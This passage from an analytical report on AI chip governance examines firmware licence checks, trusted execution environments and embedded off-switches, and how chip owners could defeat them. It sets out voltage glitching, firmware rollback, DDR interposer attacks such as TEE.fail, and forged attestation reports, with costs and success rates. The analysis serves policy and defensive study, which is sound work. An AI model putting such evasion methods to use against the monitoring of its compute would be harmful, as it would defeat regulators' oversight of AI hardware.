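The third feature is memory that the owner cannot rewrite, which stores the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Ordinary flash memory would not be enough, because an owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, erasing the record of its use. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature.

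Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists code authentication, rollback protection, the ability to revoke signing keys, and remote attestation. Petrie infers that the chip also has some protected memory, since rollback protection needs it to store the minimum firmware version, but could not tell how much of that memory is free.

The number of unused fuse bits on a chip would limit how quickly a regulator could stop it. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds. If each licence burns one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences that last about 18 days each to cover five years of continuous use. With 30 spare bits, each licence would have to last about two months, and a chip could keep running for up to two months after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

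In Petrie's alternative, the chip would send the regulator a request with a nonce whenever it starts up or runs out of allowance, as in the later off-switch design. The chip would then not need a permanent record of used licences, but the system would be more complicated and every restart would have to wait for a reply.

Public documents describe similar protection on Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's Hopper. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that chips of both generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware once it has loaded. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a small security processor starts from fixed code and checks the first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main firmware.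 The driver on the host gives the security processor the location and signature of that first piece. An administrator can therefore supply any release that Nvidia has ever signed for the chip, and only rollback protection stops the chip from loading old ones.

Boards with the same name can also have different security features. During a shortage of a separate security chip, Nvidia announced versions of six boards from its earlier Ampere generation, including the A100, without that chip. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. A regulator could still have put a licence check on such a board, but could not have obtained a signed report that the board was running it.

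Rollback protection also conflicts with what operators want, because a new release sometimes causes faults and the quickest repair is to go back to the previous one. AMD (2025) provides a tool that can return its MI200 accelerators to a chosen earlier version, and Nvidia's update guide for its DGX B200 server has a chapter on forcing a downgrade. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, however, states that Hopper servers using its security mode with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. A licensing scheme would have to block every release without a licence check, so customers could no longer go back to those releases when a newer one caused faults.

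### Attacks on the scheme

Petrie lists the ways an owner might evade the scheme and proposes a defence against each. The last column gives the main gap each defence leaves.

| Attack | Defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Load firmware without the licence check | Signature check at start-up | Physical attack on the check, or a flaw in signed firmware |
| Return to an older signed release | Minimum version that only rises | Chips on which nobody has raised the minimum |
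| Use one licence twice | Permanent record of the last licence number | Limited protected memory |
| Copy a licence to other chips | Identity number in each licence | Chips whose identity the owner can change |
| Save licences for later | Attested proof that the chip has used its earlier licences | Licences already issued |
| Make the meter read low | Comparison of several meters | Tampering that affects all of them alike |
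| Avoid the usage check or disable the halt | Link the check to operations the chip cannot avoid | Depends on the chip's design |

Reuse and copying of licences are the simplest to prevent, because the chip only has to compare numbers. Rollback to older firmware is a bigger problem on chips that customers already own. A vendor can raise the minimum firmware version on new chips at the factory, but someone has to install the update on existing ones. If the owner never installs it, the chip will keep running without a licence.

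Petrie proposes that governments compel the update where they can, or that owners who refuse lose their warranty or their favourable status for future chip purchases. The updated chip would then attest its new minimum version to the regulator. These incentives suit a company that expects to buy more chips from the same vendor, but are unlikely to persuade a smuggler, who has no warranty or export status to lose. In practice, the scheme would therefore apply mainly to new chips and to owners who cooperate.

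Stockpiling licences requires no technical skill. A company that expects the regulator to cut it off could collect them in advance, and 50 of Petrie's example licences would run a chip for almost eleven months. Requiring proof that the chip has used its earlier licences would keep the reserve small. The alternative, in which the chip accepts only a licence that answers its latest request, would prevent most stockpiling.

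Meters are harder to protect because an owner might interfere with the wires that carry their signals. Petrie would have the firmware compare several clocks and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. That penalty discourages attackers from experimenting, but a fault in an honest owner's chip would trigger it too.

The halt is the least developed part of the design. Petrie writes only that defences will depend on how a vendor implements the halt, and O'Gara and colleagues call for research into how owners could get round the limits that current chips can impose. They point out that secure boot is already an extreme limit, because a chip whose firmware fails the check does not start. A licence has the harder task of stopping a chip that is already running and whose owner wants it to continue.

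### One flawed release

Secure boot accepts a flawed release as long as its signature is genuine. Suppose version 7 of a chip's licence-enforcing firmware has a bug that lets an owner skip the licence check, and version 8 fixes it. A chip that has installed version 8 and raised its minimum accepted version to 8 will refuse version 7. Every other chip will accept version 7, including chips that never ran it. An owner whose chips are on version 6 can read about the bug a year later, install version 7 and run them without licences.

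The fix in version 8 may even help the attacker, because anyone who has both versions can compare them to find what the vendor changed. The regulator could refuse licences to chips that do not attest to running version 8 or later, but a chip whose licence check has already been bypassed no longer needs a licence. Revoking the key that signed version 7 has a similar limitation, because an isolated chip receives the revocation only if its owner passes it on.

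The flaw is therefore a class break for all chips that have not been updated. Once someone has found it, the owner of 10,000 such chips can install the same genuine file on each of them, at almost no cost per chip and without opening any servers.

Flaws in signed firmware are common enough for a regulator to plan for them. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* describes 14 flaws that Nvidia fixed in its DGX Spark, a small AI computer, which affected every earlier version of the system software. Several were in low-level firmware, and one of those might have let an attacker run their own code. In July 2026 Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* also listed security updates for its Blackwell servers' firmware.

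Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release, outside reviewers who do not work for chipmakers, and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. These measures reduce the number of flawed releases, but a single flawed release is enough for an attacker. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang class adding location checks to chip firmware as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with well-defined boundaries and criteria for success. That seems right for writing the first version, but keeping every later version free of exploitable mistakes is a much more open-ended task when the chips' owners are looking for them.

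### Glitching a single check

An owner can also attack the signature check itself. However long the calculation, the check ends in a simple decision to continue if the signature is valid and stop if it isn't. The processor makes that decision in a few steps, each taking a tiny fraction of a second.

A processor's circuits need a steady voltage to work correctly. In a voltage glitch, the attacker lowers the voltage very briefly, so that the processor skips a step or gets a wrong result. If the drop is timed to disrupt the signature check, the chip runs the attacker's firmware as if it were genuine. The attacker doesn't need to break the cryptography or have the signing key, but a mistimed drop does nothing useful or crashes the chip.

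Petrie's 2025 paper notes that glitches against a single security mechanism are usually unreliable, but an attacker can restart the chip and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand and 1,100 attempts an hour, the attacker has about a 67% chance of success within an hour and a 99% chance within about four.

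With a second independent check, an attacker must glitch both checks during the same start-up. If each glitch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the combined chance is one in a million, and at the same rate of attempts the attack would take about 38 days on average. For the same reason, some designs repeat the licence check many times across the silicon.

### Published breaks of boot code

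The rate of 1,100 attempts an hour comes from an attack on AMD's server processors, which Buhren and colleagues described in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). Each of these processors contains a small security processor that starts first. Its fixed boot code reads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the circuit board, verifies that the key is genuine, and then uses it to check all later firmware. An attacker who gets the boot code to accept a different key can therefore sign their own firmware, and the security processor will treat it as AMD's.

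Buhren and colleagues substituted their own key and glitched the check on that key. Their main equipment was a Teensy 4.0, a hobbyist circuit board that sells for less than $50, which they controlled from an ordinary computer. An attempt took 3.14 seconds, most of it spent waiting until the processor could restart. They ran their own code on a processor from each of three successive generations, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Once they had found the right timing for a processor, the equipment could repeat the attack without supervision.

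*faulTPM* (2023) reused the attack to extract secrets from another function of AMD's security processor, one that stores keys for uses such as disk encryption. The researchers again used readily available hardware, attached without soldering. They could also alter AMD's existing firmware, sign it with their own key and start the whole processor with it. An owner attacking a licence scheme would similarly want to keep the vendor's firmware working and remove only the licence check.

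AMD could not repair the boot code in processors it had already sold, because that code is part of the silicon. The boot code checks firmware before loading it, and an update can replace only the firmware.

The boot code of Microsoft's Xbox One games console resisted public attacks for much longer, more than 12 years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful one in 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, the attack needed two voltage glitches during one start-up. The first made the processor skip the step that sets up memory protection. The second disturbed a copying operation, so the processor then ran the attacker's code. Finding the right timing took from about 100,000 to several million restarts.

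Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to see what the Xbox One's processor was doing at start-up, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The resulting attack gives complete control of the console, including its operating system, and Gaasedelen says Microsoft cannot patch it. But it works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

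| Target | Glitches needed | Effort | Repair by update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | One | Hobbyist board and two soldered wires, about 1,100 attempts an hour | No |
| Xbox One, original model | Two in one start-up | New analysis tools, about 100,000 to millions of restarts | No |

The two cases support opposite expectations about an AI chip. The AMD attack shows that cheap equipment can defeat the root of trust in an expensive data-centre processor. The Xbox suggests that well-designed boot code can resist attack for longer than a chip's useful life, since it lasted 12 years and Petrie's calculations cover only five years of licences. But its attackers were mostly hobbyists. A company that stood to regain 10,000 AI chips could pay a full-time team and sacrifice as many chips as it needed.

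Neither attack was on an AI chip. Nvidia says it added countermeasures against fault injection, the general term for glitching, to its chips in the Turing and Ampere generations. Independent testing would be needed to establish how well they work against a determined owner.

### What firmware adds to software

Putting a safeguard in firmware rather than only in software removes the easiest attack, because root access does not let an administrator sign firmware. The administrator can still, for example, refuse updates, choose among the releases that the chip accepts or disconnect the machine from the network.

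Petrie would have a regulator decide who gets licences, because a vendor might not want to offend customers by refusing licences. But the vendor would keep full control, because it signs the firmware that stores the regulator's public key. It could replace the key or remove the licence check in its next release. A thief with the vendor's signing key could do the same.

An owner with a reliable physical attack can remove the check too. As CNAS warned, commercial chip security is not usually designed to stop a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. In Nvidia's description of its security mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks and attempts to return to old software among the threats it addresses, but place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

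Petrie accepts this weakness but argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The equipment for the AMD attack was cheap, which weakens the first point. The second is stronger, because a glitch requires someone to attach equipment to each machine and repeat the attack whenever the chip restarts, whereas a flawed release can be copied as a file. An inspector might also see the equipment, although an owner could presumably remove a solderless connection before an announced visit.

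To estimate roughly how much protection the extra work provides, suppose an AI chip had a weakness like AMD's, and unlocking each chip took a $50 board and two hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then cost $1.5 million, plus the cost of developing the attack. That is more than the $1 million budget of an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale, but only 0.15% of the budget of Petrie's $1 billion clandestine project.

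## Trusted execution environments when the owner is the attacker

A licence check in firmware can limit how long a chip runs, but it doesn't show a regulator what the chip runs. The regulator could ask the operator, but would have to trust the answer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove the need for that trust. It is an isolated area of a processor that hides and protects a program even from the machine's administrator, and the processor can sign a report of the program it has loaded there.

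In commercial TEEs, a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and a customer controls the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A regulator would be a fourth party, and would suspect the one that runs the chip.

### Inside a TEE

SGX, an early TEE from Intel, protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, so developers can run ordinary software in it. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

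The processor blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading the protected memory. It also encrypts that memory, because most of a server's memory is on separate modules, and anyone with physical access to the server could tap the wires between them and the processor. Intel (2026) explains that its encryption engine sits on this path, so data is in plain text only inside the processor.

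Attestation works as it does for firmware, except that the signed hash covers the code loaded into the virtual machine. Certificates from the vendor confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and show whether the chip's firmware is current. On Intel systems, the certificates depend on an especially valuable key, the provisioning certification key, which the machine uses to certify the keys that sign individual reports.

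An attestation report covers only what the processor measured. If a setting that affects the program is not measured, an operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the hash. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses.

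### What a regulator could learn

Suppose a developer has promised to offer the public only a model that passed a safety test. The regulator reviews a program that loads a model, checks that its hash matches the tested model's, and passes every request through a filter for dangerous uses. The developer runs this program in a TEE. The regulator learns from the TEE's signed report that the approved program is running, and the program discloses only agreed facts, such as the number of requests. The regulator never sees the model's parameters or the users' conversations.

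*PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest the properties of large models. It assumes that an attacker controls the host, but that Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 work as described. The usefulness of its attestation reports depends on the hardware working as described.

### Joining the CPU to the AI chip

A confidential virtual machine runs on the host's central processor (CPU), but the AI chip does most of the computing. Nvidia has therefore extended the protection to its AI chips, starting with the Hopper generation. Nvidia has published little about how this works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design on an H100 from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

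After secure boot, the driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the H100 agree on secret keys. The H100 also puts up a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read every address in a 16-megabyte block of the chip's control registers. About 8% of the reads returned values in normal mode, but only 0.02% did in confidential mode. They could not determine the purpose of every one of the 1,042 fields that remained readable.

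The virtual machine then requests the H100's own attestation report. The H100 signs a list of firmware and configuration hashes with a key it derives from a secret fused into the silicon. The virtual machine checks the certificates, compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values and, if everything matches, lets the chip start work.

Encrypted data passes between the two through a buffer in ordinary memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands to the H100's control processor were encrypted but most of the accompanying message data was not. A hostile host could watch the sequence of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them.

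The data is unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, and Gu and colleagues report that only the firewall protects it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this memory as encrypted. The memory's location lessens the risk from missing encryption, because it is in the same package as the processor and has no socket where an attacker could insert a device.

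| Connection | Protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| CPU to its memory modules | Encryption by the CPU |
| CPU to AI chip | Encryption, with some message data exposed |
| AI chip to its own memory | Firewall, no encryption |
| AI chip to AI chip, Hopper | No encryption in the eight-chip mode |
| AI chip to AI chip, Blackwell | Encryption in hardware |

The last two rows matter because large models need many chips. NVIDIA offered an eight-chip mode for Hopper servers but left out encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between chips, to improve performance. Blackwell servers with B200 or B300 chips support confidential computing on up to eight chips with NVLink encryption.

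Independent measurements broadly confirm this. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s and found that confidential mode reduced speed by 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) divided a B300 server between two confidential customers with two chips each. They measured losses of 13% to 27% for inference with standard software, mostly because of how it moved data between the CPU and the chips. A software fault prevented them from testing a workload on all eight chips. Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, and neither tested connections between servers, which a large training run would need.

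Yin and Wang also found that no attestation report includes the host program that configures the switches connecting the chips, or the routes that program sets. The customer has to trust the host for both.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the CPU's side of this arrangement. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the memory standard in current servers. The device sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic without changing it. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

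All the recorded traffic was encrypted, and they did not break the encryption algorithm. They exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic. If *P* is a block of data, *a* its address in memory and *K* the key, the processor stores the ciphertext

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*).

The key stays the same while the machine is running, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A 16-byte block has too many possible values (2^128) to list, but if a program only ever stores one of 16 known values there, an attacker who has seen the ciphertext for each can recognise them from then on without knowing *K*.

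Software that creates digital signatures often behaves in this way. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and to save time the software prepares a small table and uses successive pieces of that number to look up entries. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertext of each entry the processor fetched against the ciphertexts in the table, and so reconstructed the number from a single signing operation. The private key was then the only unknown in the signature's equation. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which an owner has.

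In this way they extracted the provisioning certification key from Intel machines whose status was "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With it they could certify their own signing keys and write reports for any program, including one running with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one forged report passed despite containing nonsensical measurements, and puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

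Nvidia's attestation failed as a consequence, because it depends on a trustworthy virtual machine on the CPU's side, and Chuang and colleagues could now forge the evidence for one. Without extracting any keys from an AI chip, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, outside any TEE while still passing Nvidia's check.

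AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software but not from a device on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. They also took a key directly from an application that a blockchain network ran in SGX, so protecting the attestation keys alone would not have been enough.

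### The two DDR4 attacks

Two other attacks appeared shortly before TEE.fail. Both worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, which for Intel meant servers with third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

WireTap, by many of the same researchers, used a passive interposer and the same dictionary method. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer. It made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker could read or write protected data through an address the processor did not protect. According to Intel (2025), both attacks can expose SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP.

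| Attack | Memory | Device | What it exploits | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive | Repeated ciphertexts | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active | Two addresses for one location | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive | Repeated ciphertexts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail works on the current generation of memory and on the TEEs that protect AI workloads, so replacing DDR4 servers will not make this kind of attack irrelevant.

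### What the attack would cost an owner

Suppose a company keeps 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers, and the regulator requires each server to attest that it is running an approved program. If the regulator checks only that the signatures are genuine, the company can carry out a class break for about $1,000 by extracting one key and using it to sign forged reports for every server.

A more careful regulator would register each server's identity and require a report signed with that server's own key. The company would then have to extract the key from every server. If each server has one key, each extraction takes 15 minutes, and a technician costs $50 an hour, the work would take about 313 hours and cost about $16,000. If opening the servers and fitting the device made the work ten times slower, the cost would rise to about $156,000, roughly a tenth of the earlier estimate for glitching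 the firmware on the same number of chips.

The attack is also harder to discover afterwards than a glitch, which an owner must repeat whenever the chip restarts. Once the company has extracted a key, it can remove the interposer and forge reports that carry a valid signature. It could also defeat a location check that relied on that key.

The regulator could respond by making the company reset its servers, which gives them new identities and makes old keys useless. But the company could attack the servers again after the inspectors left.

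### Later attacks and repairs

A further attack in May 2026, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone and no physical access. The researchers used a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its security processor, then used a second flaw to read the secret from the fuses. AMD's chips use this secret to derive the keys that sign attestation reports, so an owner who has it could presumably keep forging reports after installing an update.

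Nobody has repaired the weakness that TEE.fail exploits in existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of current CPUs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) still judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Proposed fixes try to show where a machine is, or at least who controls it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard, describes Intel's scheme, in which an owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. A customer can then check that a report comes from, say, a cloud provider's server and not from one in somebody's basement. Sakurai's own design does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds only a few milliseconds to each check.

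### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to prevent these attacks. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position, and it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations.

The vendors had already disclosed this limit. Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it said its server encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concluded that users have to trust the machine's location, and that an attestation report contains no information about where the machine is.

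For a customer of a large cloud provider, the exclusion is reasonable. According to the Ritual developer's review, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. A dishonest employee would have to get an interposer past all of them, fit it to a live server and remove it unnoticed. The provider itself risks losing its business if customers find out that it spies on them.

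A data centre's guards are no help to a regulator when the company under suspicion owns the site, because they work for that company. The owner's signed statement that a machine belongs to it doesn't help either, since the regulator already knows that and is worried about what the owner will do. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's own machines, but those attackers are the main concern in governance.

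NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that protection "extends to on-premises model deployments" and keeps proprietary models secure there. When an AI developer installs its model on a customer's servers, the customer controls the building and may be the party most interested in copying the model. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but that word hardly describes an attack using a device that hobbyists can build for under $1,000.

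Several blockchain networks have already tested trusted execution environments with untrusted owners. They let anyone join with a machine that could produce a valid attestation report, whoever owned it and wherever it was. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the WireTap or TEE.fail attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, and none said it would continue to rely on attestation alone.

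A regulator could itself vouch for the machines instead of relying on the owner. One industry project, Proof of Cloud, already sends witnesses to confirm that a particular provider has particular processors. But a visit shows only who had them that day, and the project has not yet deployed the continuous monitoring it plans. A regulator would need similar monitoring, through cameras, seals or a permanent presence, and the security of the reports would then depend largely on that monitoring.

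### The case for using TEEs anyway

A June 2026 essay by Gloria Z accepts most of these weaknesses and still recommends TEEs. Z wrote it for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict international limits on AI. The views are the author's, not MIRI's.

Part of the argument for TEEs is privacy. Governments might otherwise enforce rules on AI use by collecting and reading people's conversations. With a TEE, they could require every request to pass through an approved filter and check only that the filter is running. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer without trusted hardware, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

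TEEs are also available now. Nvidia supports them on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms, while most other hardware proposals need new chips. Companies are also paying to develop them. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to keep users' data private from the company running the service. Gloria Z hopes regulators could build on the same infrastructure instead of asking companies to install something that brings them no profit.

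The argument from commercial demand is the weakest of these, because customers want protection from a different attacker. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from making their products resist extreme adversaries. The history of SGX suggests that they may even weaken that resistance. The version for personal computers changed the ciphertext at every write and so resisted this kind of attack. When Intel brought SGX to servers, it gave up that protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. This gave server buyers the capacity they needed, but regulators would have preferred the protection.

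Gloria Z is most concerned that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Chip designs, supply chains and factories are closed, so a state that distrusts the vendor cannot confirm that the TEE works as described. An auditor could be given access, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. For example, Gu and colleagues, experienced researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, had to infer from patents which of the H100's processors performs each security task, and their sources disagreed in places.

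Gloria Z expects open chip designs to improve this. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security components, some of which are already in commercial products. Someone would still have to confirm that a finished chip matches the published design, with no hidden changes made at the factory.

Auditing would not have prevented TEE.fail, however. Intel had published the type of encryption it used, and its limits, years earlier. An open design with the same weakness would leak in the same way, so regulators need a design that they can inspect and that also resists tampering by its owner.

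### Which faults a new design can repair

Gloria Z describes the security problems of TEEs as numerous but fixable. Many of them are fixable if replacing the processor counts as a fix.

Encryption that changes with every write, as in the older SGX, would prevent repeated ciphertexts and so stop the dictionary method behind WireTap and TEE.fail. Until new processors offer this, programmers can mix fresh random data into sensitive values each time they store them, but this uses more memory and has to be done separately in each program.

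A processor can detect altered data with an integrity check. It computes a short code from each piece of data, stores the code alongside, and recalculates it when the data returns. Recent Intel Xeons offer this as an option with a 28-bit code, so a random change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts. Intel says this mode provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not stop TEE.fail, which only reads data.

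An attacker can still save a piece of data with its valid code and put both back later. To detect this, the processor needs a freshness check, such as a counter that rises with every write and the attacker cannot turn back. Intel's table of protections, revised in April 2026, lists no protection against physical replay in either of its modes.

| Fault | Repair | Possible on existing machines? |
|---|---|---|
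| Same data gives same ciphertext | Encryption that changes at every write | Only within individual programs |
| Altered data passes unnoticed | Integrity code | On some recent Intel processors |
| Old data passes as current | Counter that cannot go back | No general repair |
| Settings missing from the measurement | Measure them | Yes, in software |
| Switch configuration missing from the report | Attest the program that sets it | Probably, in software |

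With all of these repairs, an owner would have to attack the inside of the chip's package rather than just the wires outside it. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A determined owner with spare chips could keep trying, so new designs can make physical attacks harder but not rule them out.

Better memory protection does not change who controls the keys. The vendor creates or certifies the keys that identify its chips, and anyone who can do the same can produce valid attestation reports without a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Designers could spread the trust over several parties, or derive each chip's key from random variations in its silicon, but neither is standard in the TEEs that AI companies use today.

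Even a flawless TEE cannot account for work done outside it. A report describes one virtual machine, and the host can start a second one that runs something else, or leave some chips out of the declared system altogether. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. To find the missing 1%, inspectors would have to compare the reports with other evidence, such as the site's power use, surprise challenges to individual chips, and repeat runs of randomly selected jobs.

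## Safeguards in silicon and sealed enclosures

To limit all use of a chip, and not only the work its owner places in a trusted execution environment, a safeguard has to control something that every computation needs. It also has to withstand physical tampering by the owner. Two proposals from 2025 attempt this in opposite ways. The embedded off-switch spreads thousands of small locks through the chip itself. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts one checking processor beside the chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering. James Petrie designed the off-switch and co-wrote the flexHEG proposal.

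### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls each lock a security block. Each block has its own nonce generator, signature checker and usage allowance, and goes through the licence cycle independently. It performs a small task only while it has a licence. For example, it could send a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

To defeat the off-switch, an attacker has to get past blocks all over the chip without damaging the circuits beside them. This is the reverse of most computer security, where an attacker needs only one success against a defender who has to stop every attack.

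Each block is small. Most of it is the signature checker, which has about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Every block needs its own licences, so an ordinary processor on the chip would collect the nonces, send them out and distribute the replies. That processor needs little protection because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. With 128-bit nonces, 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes of random-looking data for each round of licences. This may worry some operators of isolated data centres, who could not easily tell the nonces from encrypted secrets.

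### What the redundancy is worth

Suppose an attacker has a method that disables one block 99% of the time without harming the chip. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling them all and freeing the chip is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of freeing it, the method would have to work 99.93% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the chip needing every block. On average, the attacker's method leaves ten of the 1,000 blocks working. If the chip could still compute with up to ten of its small tasks blocked, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.004% to about 58%. Chipmakers already routinely work around dead areas by selling chips with some faulty units switched off. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must circumvent every block and in another that disabling the majority is enough. A real design would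 have to settle this by giving the blocks tasks that the chip cannot route around.

The calculation also fails if the blocks share a flaw. If the signature checker accepts a certain malformed licence, one message opens every identical block on every chip, and adding more blocks does not help. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on each chip. If a flaw opened half of the 1,000 blocks, the 99% method would defeat all of the other 500 about 0.7% of the time. If a flaw opened 900, that chance would rise to about 37%. A design that appears in only a few blocks therefore adds little protection.

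A voltage glitch could also affect many blocks at once, because they share a power supply. Petrie proposes having each block make its checks at random moments, so that one glitch cannot disrupt them all, and adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a glitch.

An attacker might not need to defeat any blocks if some of the chip's circuits can do useful work without them, because a programmer could rewrite the workload to use only those circuits. Auditors could guard against this by checking the layout to confirm that every path for calculation and data passes through several blocks. They would have to examine the whole chip, including the parts the vendor most wants to keep secret, and repeat the work for each new chip model.

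### Cutting, probing and measuring

A focused ion beam machine fires charged atoms at a chip to remove material from a tiny area. With a suitable gas it can also deposit metal, so it can cut one wire and connect two others. An attacker could use it to fix a circuit block's output permanently at "authorised".

According to Petrie, the most common chip-editing machines, which use gallium, cannot resolve features as small as those on AI chips made with processes below 7 nanometres. Designers can make editing harder by placing the security transistors right next to essential ones, so that a slightly misplaced cut ruins the chip. They can also duplicate the allowance counter so that one cut is not enough.

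Petrie gives no price for an edit, but a $1 billion project to free 10,000 chips could spend at most $100,000 on each. That is $100 per block if a chip has 1,000 blocks, or $10 if it has 10,000. If each edit took an hour, freeing 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take more than 1,100 machines running nonstop for a year. Ansari's view that editing chips one by one does not scale is therefore well supported for the off-switch, provided that the chip needs nearly all of its blocks. It is less well supported for a design with a single point of control, where the attacker could spend the whole $100,000 on one edit.

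In microprobing, an attacker opens the chip's package and touches fine needles to its wires to read the signals. A related method shines a laser on the transistors and reads their state from the reflected light. In side-channel measurement, the attacker leaves the circuits alone and records the chip's power use or radio emissions while it calculates with a secret key. The attacker then combines many recordings to work out the key.

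These methods extract secrets, but Petrie's main block stores only a public key, which is not secret. Some of the alternative blocks do store secrets. Petrie would give each of these blocks a different secret, so that reading one would not unlock the rest.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block. The budget "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, circuits that take the same time whatever the key, and masking, which mixes random numbers into a calculation so that its power use does not reveal the key. Smartcards and payment terminals need such defences, which take up chip area, use power and require design effort.

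This objection applies mainly to the blocks that hold secrets. Masking and constant timing protect keys, so the main block could omit both and would need only the glitch detectors. The chip also has room for larger blocks. At five times the size, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100, and 1,000 would take up 0.25%.

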